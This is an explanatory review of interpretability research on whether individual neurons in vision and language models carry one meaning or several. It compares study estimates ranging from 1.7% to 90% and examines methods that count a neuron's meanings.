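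They counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeded 0.04. Then they applied a random rotation to one layer, which replaced its 256 activations with 256 mixtures of them but preserved all the information. After they retrained the later layers, the network was almost as accurate with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%), but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

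Their results also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Some of the random mixtures, including one for heads, had top images that looked highly consistent, but these mixtures matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. Similar images produce similar activations in every neuron, so they tend to rank close together along any direction. A few top images can therefore look coherent even if the direction has no clear meaning.

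This is good evidence that single neurons in that network are more meaningful than random directions, but not that each has one meaning. A score of 0.04 is low. If a neuron's region and a concept's region each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 80, the score is 80/1,920, or just above 0.04, although 92% of the neuron's region lies outside the concept. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the best label when several fit. In GoogLeNet, they found one neuron that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to jets and white ellipsoids. The second could detect a pale, elongated shape, but researchers would not discover this using a list of concepts that lacks such a shape.

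For BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found no advantage for single coordinates. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
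| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that people sometimes see patterns in unrelated text, and some people do so much more than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. But this can't explain why neurons and random directions both scored around 80%. A better explanation is that BERT groups similar sentences together, which affects every direction.

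These results are consistent if neurons differ from other directions because of the activation function. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer in which each neuron had its own ReLU, whereas BERT applies no such function to the individual numbers in its final vector. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that single MLP neurons predict compound words better than random combinations also fits this explanation. But the two studies with random rotations or directions also used different measures, so the activation function may not be the whole explanation.

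Researchers can also use an entire random network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social situations, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point to similar errors in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

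An untrained network would be a useful control for recursive generalization. Its neurons also have top-activating examples, but no training has extended their responses from one meaning to the next. If people could link those examples into chains as easily as they do in a trained network, the chains would reflect similarities in the data or people's own imagination.

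## What share of neurons has one clear explanation?

Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a neuron for "blue" has a large activation whenever the current word is "blue" and stays close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Few real neurons fit this ideal. To count the ones that come close enough, researchers have to decide which activations to examine and how much variety to allow under one description.

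### Fitting formulas to vision neurons

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which matches each vision neuron to one concept from a labelled set of images. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". If a neuron responds to several things, the combination can name them all, and a person can judge whether they belong together.

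They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. In their test images, people had marked the areas covered by 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and types of scene. For each of the layer's 512 neurons, they did the following:

1. **Score single concepts.** As in Network Dissection, they took the regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and used the Jaccard index to compare them with each concept's regions.
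2. **Combine the best ones.** They kept the ten best concepts, joined them to other concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten best formulas.
3. **Repeat.** They added one concept at a time until the formulas contained up to ten.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels. "Tennis court" covers 300 pixels, half of them in the active area, so it scores 150/1,150, or 0.13. "Baseball field" covers 300 different pixels, also half in the active area. The formula "tennis court OR baseball field" scores 300/1,300, or 0.23. The score would be the same if the second concept were "dentist's chair" covering the same pixels, so a person still has to decide whether the concepts are related.

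Over all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For neuron 106, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored only 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general, except football fields.

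Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their formulas by hand:

| What the concepts in the formula had in common | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A subject, such as towers or bathrooms | 50 | 39% |
| Something visible, though their names seem unrelated | 28 | 22% |
| They describe a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue | 10 | 8% |
| At least some had nothing evident in common | 40 | 31% |

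The judges concluded that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. This split depends heavily on what the judges noticed. One formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a random mixture, but all three have vertical rails, a feature the dataset had no label for. A judge who missed every such visual similarity would have put the meaningful share at 47%, and a more observant judge might have found meaningful combinations in some of the 40 neurons classed as polysemantic.

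The formulas also left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. If a formula and a neuron's active region cover equal areas, a score of 0.099 means only about 18% of each overlaps the other. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or concepts missing from the dataset. So 69% is the share of neurons whose best formula made sense to a person, even if it fitted the neuron loosely.

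A close fit doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. Mu and Andreas fitted formulas to neurons in a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Neuron 870, which mainly responds when the first sentence mentions a man and the second does not, had a fit score of only 0.123. Neuron 473 scored 0.586, but they called it unclear. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". A large share of sentence pairs meet those conditions, so the formula overlaps well with any neuron that fires on most pairs.

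### Including the weaker firings

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used the same set-up but looked beyond the strongest 0.5% of activations. They divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and fitted a formula of three concepts to each band. They also judged 128 random neurons by hand. This time a neuron passed only if the formulas for all five bands were related. About 15% passed, and the rest counted as polysemantic.

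Neuron 455 responded to streets, and the settings became more specific as its activation increased. Neuron 368 responded to windmills in one activation band, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

Much of the increase could come from the stricter rule, which gave each neuron more chances to fail. If each of the five bands independently had the 31% chance of failing that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest firings, the chance of passing all five would be 0.69⁵, or about 16%. So 84% of neurons would count as polysemantic even if weak firings were no more mixed than strong ones. This is only a rough guide, because a real neuron's bands are not independent and the rule also required them to be related to one another.

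Some weak activations may have no meaning. In the lowest band, 93% of neurons had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", as did 37% in the next band. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula for every band in untrained networks, so they think the method returns these formulas when activations are random. The formulas still fitted well because common colours and weak activations both cover large areas. The average score was 0.27 in the lowest band and 0.09 in the highest. If a judge counted these formulas as extra meanings, the polysemantic share would be too high. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgements subjective and the percentages only indicative.

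### What people could explain in language models

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested how many neurons in language models a person could explain at first glance. For each neuron, evaluators read about 20 passages containing tokens that strongly activated it, then recorded whether they had quickly found a clear hypothesis for its behaviour. They found one for 35% of ordinary neurons.

The main purpose of the study was to see whether a different activation function would raise that percentage. The researchers trained models with one called SoLU:

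SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals entering a layer's neurons. Softmax converts them into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives by far the largest shares to the largest totals. If four neurons have totals of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first keeps 95% of its total and outputs 3.79. If the totals are (2, 2, 2, 0), the first three each keep only 32% and output 0.64. So a feature represented by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons becomes much weaker.

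Evaluators found a clear hypothesis for 60% of the SoLU neurons. They judged 60 neurons of each kind at each of five model sizes, up to 50 billion parameters. Some of them had co-written the study, so it was sensible to keep them from knowing which kind of neuron they were judging.

The increase from 35% to 60% may overstate how much more of the model people could understand, because SoLU may have made some features easier to find by hiding others. Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's outputs. But this step can amplify weak activations when no neuron is firing strongly, so the models may have kept some features in combinations of weak activations. An evaluator who read only the examples that activated a neuron most strongly would miss these features.

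A year later, Bricken and colleagues got a much worse result for their one-layer model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rating scale. Cammarata explains that a score of 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis.

This result conflicts less with the 35% than it seems to. The median would still be 0 if 35% of neurons had scored high and the rest had scored 0. Bricken and colleagues also sampled examples from the whole range of activation, whereas the SoLU evaluators saw passages where the neuron fired strongly.

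### Explain, simulate and score

People cannot read passages for every neuron in a large model. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2023, gave the task to GPT-4. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with about 307,000 neurons, in three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 read passages on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
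2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received the description and other passages, without the activations, and predicted the activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If s_t is the predicted activation on token t, a_t is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the explanation score is:

score = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ (s_t − s̄)² × Σ (a_t − ā)² )

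A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for, so an explanation needs a score of about 0.71 to account for half of it.

GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%). Cammarata, who started the project, now calls this its most generous measure.

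However, a low score does not by itself show that a neuron is a mixture. Suppose we test two invented neurons on eight words, and each either fires at full strength or not at all:

| | Judge neuron | Dog-and-tax neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on | judge, magistrate | puppy, kennel, leash, audit |
| Explanation | "legal words" | "dogs" |
| Predicted to fire on | judge, magistrate, contract, appeal | puppy, kennel, leash |
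| Score | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Variation accounted for | 33% | 60% |

The judge neuron has one meaning but scores below half because its explanation is too broad. The dog-and-tax neuron passes even though its explanation leaves out one of its two meanings. A neuron can also score low because it responds to something people have no word for, or because GPT-4 interprets the description correctly but can't predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token.

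The 1.7% depends on how simple the neurons are, how well GPT-4 described them, and how well it could predict activations from a description. The true share of neurons with one meaning could be lower, since some of the 5,203 could have more than one meaning, and it could certainly be higher.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In October 2026, Cammarata published a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with gated neurons. It came from what he called preliminary audits and counted each neuron's two poles separately:

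| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports roughly similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These categories don't include a separate one for a pole with two clear but unrelated functions, which is what most people mean by polysemantic. Such cases must be rare enough to be lost to rounding, or else be counted as "not yet understood". Cammarata gives more direct evidence elsewhere in the essay, where he reports that about 97% of the neurons in sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. He adds that these samples were relatively small.

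Cammarata also warns against relying on the 90% figure, which he describes as a broad pointer rather than something precise. The share varies with depth in the network, how many weak activations one includes, and what one regards as a single thing. He included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter much more.

In Cammarata's experience, a neuron's weaker activations are mostly for things related to its main subject. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who requires a neuron to have one exact meaning could call both polysemantic, while Cammarata would say that each has one main subject and some related ones.

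### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, neuron designs, explainers, units counted and tests, so it is impossible to work out how much of the gap comes from any one of these differences. The other studies allow two cleaner comparisons. La Rosa and colleagues used nearly the same set-up as Mu and Andreas but classed 85% of neurons as polysemantic instead of 31%, mostly because they included weaker firings and required all the firings to be related. The SoLU researchers kept the test the same and raised the explainable share from 35% to 60% by changing the model.

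Researchers who count only strong firings define "strong" in different ways. Some keep a fixed percentage of positions or tokens, as Mu and Andreas did, and others keep activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose the invented neuron that responds to chess, recipes and software licences fires on 500 of 100,000 tokens. The top 0.5% of tokens then includes all 500 firings, of which 22% are about chess. A threshold at half the maximum activation keeps only the strongest 100, of which 70% are about chess. For a neuron that fires on 10% of tokens, the top 0.5% would include only the strongest twentieth of its firings. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons, because he thinks each neuron's own range and frequency of activation should count. Adjusting the standard for each neuron is reasonable when studying individual neurons, but it makes percentages from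 different studies harder to compare.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage. A hundred gated neurons have 200 poles. If 180 of these have one main job, the other 20 belong to between 10 and 20 neurons, so 80 to 90 neurons have one main job at each pole. If the two poles of a neuron never had the same job, 90% of poles could have one main job even though no neuron had only one. This problem does not arise for ReLU neurons such as those in ResNet-18.

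The explainer matters because a neuron can be simple in a way that a particular tool can't detect. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until someone checked the next word, which the tool didn't take into account. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and stronger models may write better descriptions. Running a modern explainer on the old GPT-2 XL neurons and scoring the results with the old formula would test this. If the share stayed near 2%, better explainers would not account for much of the gap. Goodfire's technical paper by Tigges and colleagues tests its descriptions in several ways, including simulation, which is closer to the 2023 method than an overall judgement of a neuron's function is.

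The share probably differs between models too. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. This is a larger change than SoLU produced, but it concerns one layer of an image network, and the judge had already spent a long time studying these neurons. Bills and colleagues' scores also varied with layer and model size, so an average over one model may not hold for another.

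Finally, the researchers used different standards for what counts as one thing. Mu and Andreas accepted any combination of related concepts as meaningful. By that standard, the poles with two related jobs should count as well, and the figure for Qwen3-32B would be about 97% rather than 90%. Bills and colleagues' test is much stricter. If a short description covers only a neuron's main job, the predictions miss its other firings and the score falls, however closely related those firings are, whereas a person who reads the same examples might label them all "Trump".

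### Objections to the 90%

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

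The estimates give some support to the objection about readability. A person can recognise a neuron with "one main job, often with small related offshoots", but that description doesn't show how well the person could predict when the neuron will fire, or what the model would do without it. The 97% figure also means only that the mixtures are not arbitrary, which is weaker than saying that each neuron has one meaning.

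Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, criticised the essay more broadly. According to MIT Technology Review, whose account *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because they are shares of different things. Someone could describe every neuron correctly and still not know how a model combines thousands of them to write a program or decide to mislead a user. It is hard to see how anyone could measure "inner workings" precisely enough to give a percentage, so the 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing". That figure does not show that the audit's judgements about individual poles were wrong.

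Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and also said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. The complaint about evidence was fair in October, because the essay is labelled a working hypothesis and the audits behind its main percentage were preliminary. The criticisms do not address the technical results, which Tigges and colleagues published later, on 10 November.

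Cammarata accepted some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news had limits and was not a full solution. He defended the message as a source of hope for an AI safety community short of optimism. He did not address how the audit's categories would compare with the results of a stricter test of the same neurons.

### The estimates side by side

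The table includes Goh and colleagues' small sample from CLIP. Each percentage is the share of neurons, or of poles in the last language-model row, that passed the study's own test.

| Source | Model | Sample | Judge | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18, last convolutional layer | 128 random neurons | People | Related concepts at the strongest 0.5% of positions | 69% |
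| La Rosa and colleagues | ResNet-18, last layer | 128 random neurons | People | Related concepts in all five bands of activation | about 15% |
| Goh and colleagues | CLIP, last convolutional layer | 50 neurons | People | Interpretable, with no unrelated parts | 76% |
| Cammarata | InceptionV1 with an improved architecture | Last layer | Cammarata | Easily interpretable | 99–100% |
| SoLU study | Five ordinary transformers | 60 neurons from each | People, blind to the type of model | Clear hypothesis found quickly from strong firings | 35% |
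| SoLU study | Five transformers with SoLU | 60 neurons from each | People, blind to the type of model | Clear hypothesis found quickly from strong firings | 60% |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Neurons, with examples from the whole range of activation | One researcher, blind to the type of unit | Rating out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | About 307,000 neurons | GPT-4 | Description accounts for over half of the variation | 1.7% |
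| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles, in preliminary audits | Cammarata's team | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% of poles |

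## How many separate meanings does a typical neuron have?

A pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish a neuron with two meanings from one with twenty. Other researchers have counted a neuron's meanings or graded how mixed it is, and most of their counts fall between about two and five. These are not counts of unrelated meanings, because several of the methods cannot return a count of one and most can count variants of a single meaning separately.

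### Patterns in the strongest examples

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made an early count by hand. They used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

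The random sample is a strength, but a pattern isn't necessarily a separate meaning. The paper lists all 25 examples for one layer 5 neuron that has two patterns. The first is that the text ends with the word "press", which is true of 21 examples. The second is a connection with the press or the news, which the annotator saw in four examples, three of which also end with "press". Someone else might count only one meaning, the word itself, or might separate pressing a button from the news media. Another two examples end with "switched", but a pattern needs at least three.

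Only one person annotated each neuron, so we can't tell how much the average would change with different annotators.

### A neuron shared by 475 dictionary entries

A far larger number comes from counting the sparse-autoencoder entries that involve a neuron. Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, studied a two-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, with a dictionary of 32,768 entries for its last MLP layer. Squaring the components of an entry's direction d shows how much of it belongs to neuron i:

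share_i = d_i² / (d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …)

Neuron 703 had the largest share of any neuron in 475 entries, while most neurons had the largest share in only a handful.

The largest share can still be small. If an entry has a component of 0.2 for neuron 703 and 0.1 for each of 96 other neurons, neuron 703 has a share of 4% and the others have 1% each. The entry counts towards the total for neuron 703, although the other neurons make up 96% of its direction.

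Anders labelled about 100 of the 475 entries that had the strongest activations, and 50 that pointed most towards neuron 703. The strongly active ones were fairly easy to label and included "Once upon a time", excitement that leads to an exclamation mark, and verbs ending in "-ing". But neuron 703 made up little of their directions, and the other 50 were harder to interpret. Anders concluded that the most interpretable entries are not mostly aligned with any single neuron.

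Someone reading the neuron's own top examples would therefore not find a separate meaning for each of the 475 entries. Several entries also cover the same subject, such as the opening of a story, and a larger dictionary might divide that subject further.

### Sorting firings into clusters

Most newer methods automate what Geva's annotators did:

1. **Collect.** Researchers gather inputs on which the neuron fires strongly.
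2. **Embed.** A second model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together. One common choice, k-means, needs to know the number of groups, k, in advance. Another, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and infers their number, but it needs a minimum group size.
4. **Test.** The researchers check whether the groups are more distinct than chance would produce.

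A standard measure of distinctness is the silhouette coefficient. For each input, a is its average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The coefficient's average over all inputs is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart, but it can be well above zero even when there is no gap between the groups. For example, if six images lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line and we split them in the middle, the average is 0.51. If they lie at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, it is 0.87. A neuron whose images vary smoothly, say from small dogs to large ones, could therefore seem to have two groups, so researchers need a baseline. The coefficient also requires at least two groups, so a method that maximizes it will never report a single group.

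### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, applied this procedure to the image classifier ResNet-50. They took the 50 image patches that most excited each neuron and embedded them with CLIP. They then ran k-means with two, three, four and five groups and kept the number with the highest silhouette. Their index has three components:

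- **S** is the average silhouette.
- **Q** measures how well the groups match the categories of the images. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they correspond exactly.
- **D** measures how clearly each group matches a description. CLIP compares the group's average embedding with 1,602 short texts, and D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the groups.

Each component is then compared with its values on 20 randomized versions of the data, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For S, the calibrated value is:

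Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − μ)/σ))

The same formula gives Q̂ and D̂, and the index is Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂. The formula maps a component at chance level to 0.5, so a neuron at chance on all three components has an index of 0.125. A neuron two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.68.

Gupta and Kumar describe a baseline for S that rotates all the embeddings by the same random amount. Rotation does not change the distances between embeddings, so the silhouette should stay the same and Ŝ should be about 0.5 for every neuron. Yet they report that Ŝ alone perfectly separated real neurons from the baseline in the network's last stage, which is inconsistent with the baseline they describe.

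A different weakness of D is that it does not measure how much the groups differ from each other. If both groups clearly match "dog", D is high even though the neuron may have only one meaning. Q could also be high if the groups were two dog breeds.

Channel 1680 is their main example of a mixed neuron. About 54% of its patches show column-like vertical structures and 46% show foliage or textured backgrounds (a caption gives 54% and 44%). Channel 1721, by contrast, consistently fires on dog faces. The algorithm still divided its patches by pose and viewpoint, but the index was lower.

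Among the high-scoring neurons in the last stage, most had two or three groups and very few had four or five. The search started at two groups and left out low-scoring neurons, so we can't infer from these counts how many meanings a typical neuron has.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting a new patch over the part of an image that excited the neuron most:

| New patch | Change in activation |
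|---|---|
| From the same group | Rose by 0.15, relative to the neuron's usual range |
| From another of the neuron's groups | Fell |
| From an unrelated neuron | Fell |
| From the same group, but pasted elsewhere in the image | Almost none at the original spot |

They take this as evidence that the groups matter causally. But patches from the neuron's other group were also among the 50 that activated it most strongly, so a neuron that responds to both groups should have responded well to them. The fall may mean that a patch activates the neuron most strongly in its usual surroundings. Pasting patches from both groups into the same neutral images would test more directly whether the neuron responds to each group.

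### Letting the data set the number

Gupta and Kumar, in *DPMI*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposed an index that does not need a preset number of groups. For each neuron, they fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that infers how many components the data support. The index weights this number by how far apart the components are, using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs:

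JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are two distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For instance, if P is split equally between low and medium values, and Q between medium and high ones, the divergence is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The weighting reduces the score of a neuron with many components but little separation between them.

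They tested the index on cases where they knew the answer, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On a toy benchmark, the correlation was 0.755, higher than for any of seven alternatives. They also tested it on a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, by comparing it with an independent answer from Fourier analysis, which breaks a neuron's responses into waves. That correlation was only 0.255. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the index would often rank two neurons in that model the wrong way round.

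Across six architectures, neurons in language models were more polysemantic than neurons in vision models by 0.80 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random language-model neuron would score higher than a random vision neuron about 71% of the time. Gupta and Kumar call this a robust law and report a p-value below 10⁻¹²⁹. The p-value is so small partly because the sample includes many neurons, and neurons in the same model are not independent. With only six architectures, the gap could also come from other differences between the models, such as their activation functions.

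### Five descriptions for every neuron

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues added written descriptions to the clusters. For each neuron, they took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, embedded them, and sorted them into five clusters with k-means. A language model then described each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. The neuron's polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, so a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

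There are always five groups, and the score is meant to show when all five share one meaning. If a neuron responded to units of time, its excerpts might fall into groups about cooking, sport and travel, but the descriptions of the groups should all mention time.

Seven people rated eight examples in the same way, and their ratings generally agreed with the automatic scores. One neuron in GPT-2 XL received an automatic score of 0.38 and a human score of 0.40. In another case, five varied descriptions replaced an earlier study's label of "possibly monosemantic".

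Kopf and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions predicted firing. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description, and they measured how often such a text activated the neuron more than a random text did. A result of 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Best of the five descriptions | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The best description scores higher partly because it is chosen from five. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that even when a GPT-2 XL neuron's five descriptions were written for other neurons, the best one scored 0.65. The real descriptions did much better. But in Llama, the average description was barely better than chance, so many of the five supposed meanings did not predict when the neuron would fire.

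This may be partly because the method ranks excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens. An excerpt where the neuron fires at 10 on a single word and is otherwise silent averages 0.02, while one where it stays at 0.1 throughout averages five times as much. The chosen excerpts may therefore miss a neuron's strongest activations on single words.

### Counting the parts of a description

Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope groups statements about what activates a neuron, rather than the activating texts themselves. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations from strongly activating texts, then splits them into separate conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". HDBSCAN clusters the embeddings of these conditions, and each cluster counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then revises one explanation per cluster for up to five rounds, and the method keeps revisions that better predict the neuron's activations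 on held-out text.

Liu and colleagues give results for four layers of each model, which average out as follows:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, as in Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL. But the scores are not comparable with that study's, because the texts here come from strongly activating examples and the neurons are the ones that fired most often in each layer.

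A group can contain as few as two statements, so the count depends heavily on how many details the explanations include. For example, neuron 6025 in layer 5 of Llama has three listed meanings: fields or attributes that a program accesses, programming keywords such as "Select" and "fields", and function names with their parameters. All three relate to computer code, and the first two overlap.

Llama's neurons may have twice as many meanings as Gemma's, or GPT-4o may have written longer explanations for Llama's neurons. Rewriting the descriptions cannot correct the count, because it improves each description separately and never merges two groups.

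### Labelled concepts and activation ranges

If texts already have labels, researchers can skip the clustering and check which neurons respond to several labels. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gemma-2-2B. Its "neurons" are dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

For each label, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of neurons that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. This ratio was about 38% for four parts of speech and 9% for 14 kinds of encyclopaedia article. A ratio of 38% means that between 36 and 57 of the 80 neurons on each part-of-speech list appeared on all four.

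A neuron has to be on 14 lists to count in one case and only four in the other, so the difference between 38% and 9% does not mean that neurons mix parts of speech more than subjects. A neuron can also be on every list because its activation is always high. One neuron in the paper's plots has activations of roughly 120 to 240 on news stories of every category. That ranks it among the strongest neurons for each category, but does not show that it detects any of them.

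Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how much a neuron's activations differ between labels. Their score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, extended to several distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Neurons averaged 0.31 to 0.41 on five datasets, while entries in a large sparse autoencoder averaged 0.45 to 0.71.

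They treat greater separation as a sign of monosemanticity, but a neuron can respond to several things and still separate them. If its activation is always near 10 on sports news and near 14 on business news, it responds to both, but you can tell from its activation which one the text is about.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2026) propose interpreting such neurons by activation range. For each concept, they calculate the neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the concept the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. With τ = 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the ranges in the example are 7.5 to 12.5 for sports and 11.5 to 16.5 for business, which overlap only between 11.5 and 12.5. With a standard deviation of 4, the ranges are 0 to 20 and 4 to 24, and most activations could belong to either concept.

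The paper describes the overlap between concepts as minimal, but its own measurements vary greatly. They cover pairs of concepts in the models' hidden states, which again are not MLP neurons:

| Model and texts | Pairs that overlap by less than 25% | Pairs that overlap by more than 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopaedia articles | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2, news stories | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news stories | 17.9% | 28.1% |
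| Llama-3.2-3B, texts expressing emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

So the description fits BERT on one dataset much better than it fits Llama. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap prevents complete separation. The ranges still have some practical value, because suppressing activations only within a concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron, and up to 14 points less in Llama.

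Separate activation ranges do not always correspond to separate meanings. One of their neurons activates near its science and technology average for news about computer chips, and near the top of its science and technology range for stories about subscription plans and the stock exchange. The neuron might respond to two subjects at different strengths, or it might respond to a single property, such as how commercial a story is.

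Haider and colleagues also count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one concept. In GPT-2, over 60% of the neurons in this top 30% were shared between positive and negative film reviews. Both kinds of review are about films, so the shared neurons may be responding to that topic rather than to two separate meanings.

### How much the method affects the count

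The methods differ in what they group and in which numbers they can return:

| Source | What it groups | Possible numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 25 sentence openings, by eye | Any | 3.6 on average |
| Gupta and Kumar, Polysemanticity Index | 50 image patches, by CLIP similarity | 2 to 5 | Mostly 2 or 3 for high-scoring neurons |
| Kopf and colleagues | 1,000 excerpts, by sentence similarity | 5 | 5 |
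| Liu and colleagues | Statements about the neuron | Set by the clustering | Layer averages of 2.2 to 5.5 |

The embedding determines which firings count as alike. Cammarata's neuron fires on fragments that lead to "boat". A sentence encoder would probably split those fragments into several groups, but grouping them by the next word would put them all together. The Polysemanticity Index measures this problem directly. When Gupta and Kumar used a different text encoder for 200 neurons, the old and new values of D had a rank correlation of only 0.21.

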